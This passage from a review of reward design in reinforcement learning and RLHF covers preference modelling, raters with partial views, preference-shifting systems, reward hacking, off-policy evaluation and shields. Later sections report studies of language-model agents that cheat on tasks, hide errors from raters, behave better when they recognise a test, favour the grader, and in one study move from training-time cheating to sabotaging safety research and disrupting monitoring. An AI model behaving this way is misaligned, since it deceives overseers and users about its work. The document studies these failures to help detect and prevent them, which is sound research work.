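The gain was large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. In the mazes, the weights rose sharply at moments such as a turn towards the goal or a fall. Some of the improvement may have another cause, because Preference Transformer also did well when a program generated the preferences by adding up separate step rewards, which contain no effect of order. Kim and colleagues suggest that its use of history also produces rewards that are easier to learn from. They also trained the policies on the rewards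 without the weights, so the policies did not maximise quite the same quantity that the model had fitted to the judgments.

The two simpler models did much worse with human labels than with generated ones. The program that generated the labels often disagreed with the human raters because it missed context such as the direction the agent was heading. This is a reason for caution about the results of Early and colleagues, and about any method tested only on generated labels.

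A reward model with memory will also learn the raters' quirks. Early and colleagues point out that its hidden state may represent a fact about the environment, such as an open order, or something in the rater's mind, such as a mood or a tendency to judge a clip by its best moment and its end. Designers want the robot to respond to the order, but they probably don't want it to behave carelessly for most of a clip and well only at the end. Fitting the raters' choices more accurately does not separate these two kinds of state. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) studies feedback that depends on such internal states, and notes that the best policy then depends on history too.

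More recent work changes who supplies the comparisons and what they contain. In *RLAF* (2025), an automaton ranks the clips instead of a person. The paper proves that the resulting policy is close to the best one if the preferences are consistent, the reward model can express the task and the agent explores enough. Someone must still write the automaton correctly, so the method suits tasks whose rules people already know. *PrefMoE* (2026) handles large sets of labels from raters with different standards, which a single reward model would merge. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters give reasons as well as choices and the model learns to predict both, though it still sums separate scores for each step.

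People may also judge decisions instead of results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that people's choices between clips follow regret more closely than summed reward. Regret measures how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. Suppose one clip shows the robot driving directly towards a distant desk, and another shows it dawdling beside a desk before handing over the cup. The second has the higher reward, but the first has less regret. If actions have predictable results, the two measures rank clips the same way when people are shown complete runs with the same start and end states. However, longer clips make it harder to tell which step led to the preference.

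### When raters see only part of what happened

Suppose the coffee robot's raters watch videos from a camera at the desk, which shows the handover but not the corridor. The reward is 5 for a delivery, minus 0.05 for each second of waiting. The usual route takes 60 seconds. A shortcut takes 20, but the robot scrapes a glass partition on the way, which subtracts 4.

| Route | Delivery | Waiting | Damage | True return | Return the raters estimate |
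|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Short cut | 5 | −1 | −4 | 0 | 4 |

The raters see a difference of 2 in favour of the short cut, so they prefer it 88% of the time, but they would prefer the usual route 88% of the time if they could see the corridor. More videos from the same camera would only make the mistake more certain, and better sensors or memory for the robot would not help because the raters still could not see the corridor. If the raters think a fast delivery caused damage with probability q, they value it at 4 − 4q, so they favour the usual route only when q is more than one half.

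Lang and colleagues analyse this situation in general. Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs the average return that raters would estimate from what they see. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Training on the raters' choices maximises J_obs. If the trained policy is not optimal under J, and the optimal policy does not also maximise J_obs, the trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better because raters overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, in which raters underestimate the policy less but its true return is lower. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

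In their examples, raters see only a log of what a software assistant does. If the raters are too trusting, the assistant learns to hide error messages from failed installations. If they are too suspicious of a silent log, it learns to fill the log with details the raters would rather not read. The robot's short cut past the glass partition is an example of deceptive inflation. If raters assumed damage whenever the robot was out of sight, they could teach it to take a long detour past a lobby camera, which would be overjustification.

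### Modelling what the raters saw, or showing them more

If designers know what raters believe after each video, they can fit the reward to those beliefs, but this only sometimes recovers the true return. Suppose a clean short cut is worth 4 and a damaging one 0, and raters know that half of all fast deliveries damage the glass partition. Designers can then learn only the average value of a fast delivery from the raters' choices, which is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. A reward with the two values swapped would fit every choice equally well, and a robot trained on it would try to hit the partition. Videos that showed some scrapes would let designers tell the two rewards apart, provided the reward treats a scrape as equally bad wherever it happens.

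Lang and colleagues prove a general condition. Let B be the table of beliefs that turns true returns into the raters' estimates. The choices determine the true return up to a constant only if no change G′, other than zero, satisfies

B·G′ = 0

among the changes that a reward function could produce. In the example, adding 4 to damaging short cuts and subtracting 4 from clean ones is such a change.

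Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the software example, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training never found the best policy, but training with the correct beliefs found it in three of the four. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the raters' choices had left the return ambiguous. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return when there is no such ambiguity. But when the return is ambiguous, some rewards that fit the data lead to worse policies than standard training does.

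Real beliefs are much harder to specify. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes beliefs in terms of features that matter to the rater. If a rater wrongly believes that a robot hand has grasped a ball, the method attributes the good rating to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, across all observations, cover the feature combinations that can occur. But the paper acknowledges that no one can model people's beliefs precisely, or even list all the features they use.

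Giving raters a better view is usually the simpler remedy. The coffee robot's designers could add corridor footage or an inspection of the route at the end of each day. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that small language-model agents rated only on outcomes learned to deceive. They greatly reduced the deception by adding penalties from a checker that read the full record of each run. Full records take longer to review, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgments from complete views with many quicker ones from partial views.

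### When the system changes what people want

So far we have assumed that raters' preferences are fixed, even when raters misjudge what happened. But a system that people use every day can also change their preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the MDP so that the reward function depends on a person's current cognitive state, which the system's actions can alter. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He objects at first, so the first showing scores −100, but it also makes him a believer, so each later showing scores 100. If the system maximises the total score over three or more steps, with each showing scored by Bob's view at the time, its best policy is to convert him and keep him converted. Before his conversion, Bob would want the system never to show him the theories, but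 afterwards he would want it to continue.

Adding Bob's beliefs to the state makes this problem Markov but does not solve it, because someone still has to decide which Bob should judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person comes to approve of it |
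| Initial | The person at the start | It can lock in early views, or push people into lives they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may have almost nothing left to do |
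| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait can still win, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One version that the designers consider correct | The designers must justify their choice, and harmful influence remains possible |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

The last objective allows a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having the system do nothing. Among those policies, it selects one for which no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

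Changing the planning horizon does not avoid the problem either. A short horizon prevents influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but it also leaves out long-term harms, such as users losing trust in a recommender that shows them clickbait.

A deeper difficulty is that good and bad influence can look the same mathematically. Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. A tutor who wins over a reluctant pupil could produce the same pattern of scores as the system that converted Bob. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without settling which version of a person counts.

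### Ratings of conversations

Developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and a reward model learns from their choices. The history here is the conversation, and a reward model that reads all of it can account for order and context, so adding up separate step scores is less of a problem than in robotics. The other two problems remain. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT's users rate answers without seeing the web pages the model read. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, because people judge a response after it has affected them. Flattery, a confident tone and the omission of awkward facts can raise the rating.

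Recent trials show that conversations can change what people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to randomly assigned versions of a chatbot, which sought a personal relationship to different degrees. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Participants also became sadder at the prospect of the conversations ending, and this sadness grew fastest with the relationship-seeking versions. The month of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. Early ratings therefore overestimated how much people would later like the relationship-seeking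 behaviour.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study of 981 people in which daily conversations with AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. Both trials show that AI can influence people, which Carroll and colleagues' argument requires. Neither trained a model on its participants' ratings, so they don't show that models trained with RLHF learn to seek that influence.

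Asking for ratings later can correct some of these errors. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants in two ways. In the ordinary way, a simulated customer rated the assistant at the end of the conversation. In the other, the customer rated it after learning whether the purchase met their needs. These simulated outcomes did not depend on the assistant's claims, so raising false hopes did not improve its rating. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people.

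| Measure | Immediate ratings | Ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

*The columns show how each assistant was trained.*

Immediate satisfaction alone would have shown no real difference between the two. The evidence is strong for purchases with a clear requirement, such as a television that must have 8K resolution. It is weaker for advice whose effects are slow or disputed. Another limitation is that a language model supplied the training ratings.

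Delaying the collection of ratings helps when people make wrong predictions, but it can make matters worse when the system changes their preferences. If a team waits a month before asking Bob, his preferences will already have changed, and he will say he is satisfied. A team that expects such changes should collect ratings both early and late, and ask the same questions of similar people who have not used the system. If the two groups' preferences drift apart, the team should find out whether users welcome the change before training on more of their ratings.

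## Testing whether the trained policy does what was meant

Both handwritten and learned rewards are proxies, so a high return in training does not show that a policy does what its designers wanted. How far the designers can trust the return depends on how the proxy ranks the policies that training might find.

### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

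J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and makes the true result worse. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can do harm.

One example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

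The first proxy is safe only while the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time earns 0.4 from the proxy but is worth 1.4 to the owner.

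Skalse and colleagues proved that in every MDP, if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a sum of rewards multiplied by visit counts, so it is linear in those counts. Small changes to a policy that tries every action with some probability can shift the counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small shift raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because those sets also leave room for small shifts in every direction.

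Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for their existence, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If the counts are all on one line, every reward that distinguishes the policies ranks them either in the same order as the true reward or in exactly the reverse.

The definition is strict because one badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

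### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it matches what they want in behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions that this policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

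Suppose the coffee robot's proxy reward counts the cups it sets down on desks. In each ten-minute period, the robot works in one of four ways, and its choice does not affect the next period. The true reward counts ordered cups that reach the right person, and subtracts 5 if someone has to clear away a pile of unwanted ones.

| Policy | Share of spells under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy reward minus penalty |
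|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always deliver slowly | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Always deliver at normal speed | 40% | 2 | 2 | 1.44 |
| Always deliver fast | 29.9% | 3 | 3 | 2.30 |
| Always leave cups at the nearest desk | 0.1% | 10 | −5 | −4.41 |

Under the reference policy, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.83, but the policy with the highest proxy reward has the lowest true reward. The problem shows up in only one spell in a thousand. If the reference policy never left cups at the nearest desk, the correlation would be 1 and the problem would not show up in the logs.

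Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the true result. Write J for true return, J̃ for proxy return, and σ and σ̃ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

[J(π) − J(ref)]/σ ≥ (1/r) × { [J̃(π) − J̃(ref)]/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) }

χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time they spend on each behaviour. For a policy that always does the same thing, χ² is 1 divided by the share of time the reference policy spends on that behaviour, minus 1. This gives 2.3 for fast delivery and 999 for the nearest desk. The formula guarantees that always delivering fast improves the true reward by at least 0.35, and the actual improvement is 1.01. For the nearest desk, it allows a loss of up to 7.7, and the actual loss is 7.0.

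This suggests subtracting a penalty of σ̃√(1 − r²) × √χ² from the proxy during training. The last column of the table shows the scores after this subtraction. Fast delivery now ranks first and scores higher than the reference policy, which scores 2.01.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in four simulated environments:

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
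|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

*Median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better.*

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tests. In a fifth test, on a language model, it raised the true score from the reference policy's 16.37 to 16.94, while optimizing the proxy alone lowered it to 9.16. But these results use the best of several penalty strengths, and a team that cannot measure the true reward cannot choose the strength that way. Estimating r also requires judging the true reward of at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. And staying close to a poor reference policy sacrifices a lot of true reward, as the pandemic row shows.

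Developers of language models commonly penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions instead. In insulin dosing, this penalty did not improve on the reference policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes those probabilities, but over many steps it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty in the table takes into account the states the policy reaches as well as its actions.

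The traffic, pandemic and insulin environments come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022), in which flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward than weaker ones, and the true reward sometimes dropped sharply as capability grew. A policy that passes a test with a small network or a short training run may therefore fail it with a larger network or more training, so the team has to repeat the test after either change.

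### Testing a policy from old records

When a policy is too dangerous to try without prior evidence, off-policy evaluation can estimate its return from records of decisions that people made.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski et al., 2018) describes a program that learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program sorted patients into 750 states based on 48 variables. For each four-hour period, it chose among 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The learned policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. In a second database, deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched those the program recommended.

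The reward is close to what everyone wants, so the main doubts concern the estimate. In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) ask whether the algorithm had every variable that influenced the doctors, how many of the records are relevant to the new policy, and whether the policy would behave as intended with future patients. Jeter and colleagues (2019) look at the doses proposed for individual patients and question whether the program had learned the best treatment.

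A missing variable can mislead. Suppose doctors can tell at the bedside which patients are getting worse, but nobody records it. In the data, the following 1,000 patients are all in the same state.

| Patients | Treated | Died | Not treated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 50 | 3 (6%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| Getting worse | 450 | 180 (40%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| All, as recorded | 500 | 183 (37%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

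The drug helps both groups, but it looks harmful in the records because doctors give it mostly to the sicker patients. Someone using these records would estimate that never giving the drug lowers deaths from 25% to 14%, when it would actually raise them to 30%. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. A second database does not help either if doctors there also respond to unrecorded signs. Comparing patients whose doses matched the advice with the rest has the same weakness, because patients who are easy to treat may be more likely both to receive matching doses and to survive.

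The problem here is that the state lacks the Markov property. Earlier blood pressure readings might show which patients are getting worse, and if they do, adding history to the state would partly correct the estimate.

Rarely tried actions cause a separate problem. The standard method, importance sampling, gives each patient's record the weight

w = product over all steps of π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

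where π is the new policy's probability of the dose that the patient received, and b is the doctors' probability of choosing it. If the new policy always recommends one particular dose, a single mismatch reduces the weight to zero. Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose 60% of the time, and treatment lasts two days, or 12 decisions. Only 0.6¹² = 0.2% of patients match throughout, which is about nine out of 4,000. If the policy's true death rate is 20%, there is a 13% chance that all nine survived. A team that compared 20 such policies on separate groups of patients would have a 94% chance of finding at least one with no deaths.

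Designers can limit this error by allowing only doses that doctors often gave to similar patients. They should also report the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about nine in this example. They can then calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both treatment and survival to reverse the result. After that, doctors can review the policy's recommendations without having to follow them, but only a controlled trial can show whether the policy saves lives.

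### How often language-model agents cheat

Most of the recent measurements of reward hacking come from language-model agents, because developers can run these agents directly. In these tests, cheating means scoring well by a method that the task forbids or that its designers did not intend.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* in July 2026. The language-model agents it tested had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, under rules about which systems they could touch. Another language model reviewed each run, and AISI checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had found. Every model tested attempted to cheat in some runs, although no prompt encouraged it. The monitor misses some cases, so the measured rates are lower limits. When asked, the models did not reliably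 admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

Cheating can greatly inflate a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 security tasks with three different prompts and checked each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

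Reinforcement learning itself seems to contribute to specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models, each pair being the same model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Across eight settings, the later model in every pair exploited flaws more often, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks. Some of it may reflect ability rather than inclination, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat.

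Evidence on whether reward hacking increases with general capability is mixed. AISI found no clear trend. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 leading models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes some benchmarks on which stronger models cheat more and one on which they cheat less.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses small grid worlds in which the agent receives one reward and the researchers score it with another it never sees. In one world, a shortcut is acceptable under the visible reward only when no supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts it as a violation.

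GPT-5-mini received a visible reward of 28.1 there and a hidden score of 13.4. All four models tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present.

A low hidden score in that study doesn't always indicate reward hacking. On a circular track, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells instead of completing laps, but it earned only 9 of about 50 possible points of visible reward, so it was failing at the proxy too. A high hidden score can also be misleading. In a test of whether agents resist being switched off, one model scored very well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect.

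Çağatan and Zhao's prompts did not state the goal, which might explain the failures. When they told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, but another model reached 48 without being told. They then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters). The visible reward rose while the hidden score stayed flat or fell, and giving the models a longer history did not close the gap between the two.

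Learning to cheat in training can also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks where those methods worked. As Rogero describes, the model also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety-research code 12% of the time. Further training on human feedback removed such behaviour from ordinary conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, though researchers do not fully understand why. Because Anthropic supplied the information and chose vulnerable tasks, the study does not show how often learning to cheat has these wider effects.

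### Better aims, or better reading of the grader?

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Some of the newest models cheat far less than others on its benchmark, which has 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

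| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be chance, but the differences among the leaders could be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

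A low cheating rate could mean that a model is less inclined to cheat, or that it has become better at recognising when a grader would object. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tried to separate the two by adding one line to a prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

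The newer model cheated less even without the added line, perhaps because its aims are better and perhaps also because it recognised some of those runs as tests. The work, which peralice calls tentative, covers one environment, chosen because the models cheated there. Cheating rates also depend on the tasks used. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, but Gray Swan reports the same rate for both.

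A July 2026 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined the models' aims more directly. According to Rogero's summary, the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grader wanted, then gave it tasks where these conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed. Such an agent would behave well wherever the grader is accurate, and its measured cheating would fall as graders improved, without any change in its aims. The result is for an older model, so the newest ones may have different aims.

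Lower cheating rates in tests are encouraging for tasks that resemble those tests, but they do not yet show how the models behave when they detect no sign of being checked. A penalty that catches only some cheating adds to this doubt because it can train a model to avoid detection.

### Running the test

A team should choose a measure of success before training and keep it out of the reward. It should also avoid using that measure to pick the best of many trained policies, since that turns it into another proxy. The measure needs to differ in kind from the reward. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), extra hidden tests did little to improve the detection of cheating on programming tasks, whereas a language model that judged the solutions worked well in clear cases. If the coffee robot's reward comes from a camera that counts cups, a second camera may make the same mistakes,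 so it is better to ask a sample of people whether they got the coffee they ordered.

Next, people should try to earn the reward without doing the task, and close every loophole they find. They will not find them all, and Rogero describes agents that looked for other ways to cheat after developers blocked the first. The team can also plant a harmless loophole that leaves a clear trace when an agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for coding tasks, so that a program can identify cheating without human or AI judgment. The tests should run on an isolated system. In one AISI evaluation, a mistake made the task impossible, and the agent's attempts to work around the mistake set off a security alert.

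The team should then test the agent on new layouts, harder tasks, and prompts that do and do not suggest a test. Rogero notes that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. The team also needs enough runs, because an agent that cheats 1% of the time has a 28% chance of showing no cheating in 125 runs. It takes about 300 runs without cheating to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

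### Is it the memory or the reward?

If the policy does badly on the independent measure despite a high training reward, this suggests the reward is faulty. If the training reward is also low, this suggests missing information or poor learning. Changing one thing at a time can confirm the diagnosis. In the insulin simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues kept the agent and its observations the same but replaced the proxy reward with the true one. The result improved from −599 to −43 (in thousands), so the fault was in the reward. In Mysore's CartPole experiment, adding two past observations raised the score from 43 to 500 under the same reward, so the agent had lacked memory.

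A system can have both faults, and then the result of changing only one thing may be misleading. Suppose the coffee robot visits the machine 100 times, and an order is open on 20 of those visits. Both the faulty reward and the correct one subtract 0.3 for each cup made. The faulty reward adds 1 for every cup delivered, while the correct one adds 1 only for each ordered cup delivered. The independent score is the number of ordered cups delivered minus 0.3 for each cup made.

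| Reward | Robot remembers orders? | What it learns | Training reward | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | No | Always make a cup | 70 | −10 |
| Faulty | Yes | Always make a cup | 70 | −10 |
| Correct | No | Never make a cup | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Yes | Make a cup only for an open order | 14 | 14 |

The robot becomes useful only when it has both memory and the corrected reward. A team that adds only memory will see no change and may remove it. If the team corrects only the reward, the robot will do nothing, and the team may blame the new reward. The team should therefore train all four combinations of the two changes before undoing either one. If the correct reward is too expensive to measure in the office, a simulator that records orders can supply it.

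## Building the case that the system can be trusted

Passing tests shows that a policy works under the conditions tested. Before the coffee robot works unsupervised, its designers also need arguments that it can be trusted in conditions they did not test, and outsiders must be able to check those arguments.

### What "trustworthy" means

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) divides trustworthiness into three properties. A robust policy still works when its sensors, motors or surroundings do not behave as expected. A safe policy keeps harmful events within limits during and after training. A policy that generalises works in situations that were not in its training, such as a new city for a self-driving car.

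They define robustness as doing well in the worst case:

max over π of min over U in F of J(π, U)

Here U is whatever is uncertain, such as the observations, the dynamics or the reward, and F is the set of possibilities that the designers consider. The choice of F can affect which policy ranks best. Suppose the coffee robot can drive fast or slowly but cannot tell whether the floor is wet.

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average if 10% of days are wet | Worst case | Worst case if at most 40% of days are wet |
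|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 | 10 | 55 | 10 | 40 |
| Slow | 40 | 35 | 39.5 | 35 | 38 |

*Deliveries per day.*

Slow driving is the better choice if the designers prepare for a permanently wet floor, but fast driving is better again if they know that at most 40% of days are wet. Xu and colleagues report that using such knowledge about probabilities generally gives less cautious policies.

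Robustness and generalisation depend mainly on the state. With a sensor for water, the robot could drive fast on dry days and slowly on wet ones, and the conflict in the table would disappear. Safety depends both on the state and on someone having defined which events count as harmful. Xu and colleagues take people's preferences as given, so a robot could have all three properties and still pursue the wrong reward.

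The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, covers this gap. It lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, beginning with validity (the system fulfils its intended use) and reliability. The list also includes safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. Validity depends above all on the reward, fairness often depends on both the reward and the state, and accountability depends mostly on record-keeping.

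### Limits in place of penalties

A constrained MDP keeps harm out of the reward by giving it a separate signal, the cost. The agent maximises its expected return while its expected cost stays at or below a limit d:

maximise J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

Suppose the designers accept an average of one spill a day, and the robot again has two basic policies. With a penalty of w per spill, the scores are:

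| Policy | Deliveries per day | Spills per day | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Fast | 60 | 4 | 60 − 4w |
| Fast one day in four, otherwise slow | 45 | 1 | 45 − w |

The last policy makes the most deliveries within the limit, but no value of the penalty w makes it score higher than every other policy. Always driving fast scores highest if w is below 5, and always driving slowly scores highest if w is above 5. At exactly 5, every mixture of the two scores 40, so the score doesn't distinguish the right mixture from the others.

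A fixed penalty also stops working when circumstances change. With w = 6, the robot drives slowly. If the office gets busier and fast driving makes 80 deliveries, the score for fast driving rises to 56 and the robot switches to it, causing four spills a day. A limit of one spill a day would still rule that out.

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a penalty that they adjust during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [measured cost − d])

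The penalty λ rises when spills are too frequent and falls when they are few, and η sets how fast λ changes. In this example, λ would hover around 5 while the robot switched between fast and slow driving. Spills averaged over training might meet the limit even though the final policy was the fast one. The team therefore has to deploy the mixture of fast and slow policies and measure its spills separately.

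An average limit of one spill a day permits 100 spills on one day in a hundred. The method also assumes that the state has the Markov property for costs as well as rewards, and that training records every cost. A policy that averages 0.5 spills on dry days and 3 on wet days meets the limit exactly if 20% of days are wet. In a building where 60% of days are wet, the same policy averages two spills a day, and the robot cannot respond without a water sensor.

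### Blocking unsafe actions

To prevent harms that should never happen, engineers can add a shield, a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that could lead to harm. The shield does not depend on the reward, so a mistake in the reward cannot disable it.

To build a shield, engineers need a model of which states could follow each action. They start with all the states that are not themselves harmful. They then remove any state where every available action could lead outside the set, and repeat until there are no more states to remove. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the robot inside the remaining set.

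For example, suppose the robot approaches a stairwell at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step, and can change its speed by one cell per step. If it is one cell from the edge and moving at 2, it can slow only to 1 and still goes over. The engineers remove that state. The shield must therefore block a speed of 2 at three cells from the edge, even though the next step would leave the robot on the floor.

The shield allows full speed four cells from the edge, because a robot two cells away can still brake in time. But if the robot slides on a wet floor for one step at its old speed before it slows, it goes over the edge even though the shield allowed that speed. If no sensor detects water, the engineers have to assume that every floor is wet and accept a slower robot.

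A shield also prevents only the harms its designers listed. One that checks actions at the stairwell would not stop the robot from earning reward by repeatedly setting down and lifting the same cup.

### Enforcing a rule the robot cannot check

Some rules depend on facts that the agent cannot sense. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a separate program for such rules, named after a device that restricts droids in Star Wars. The program has its own sensors and belongs to whoever has authority over the agent.

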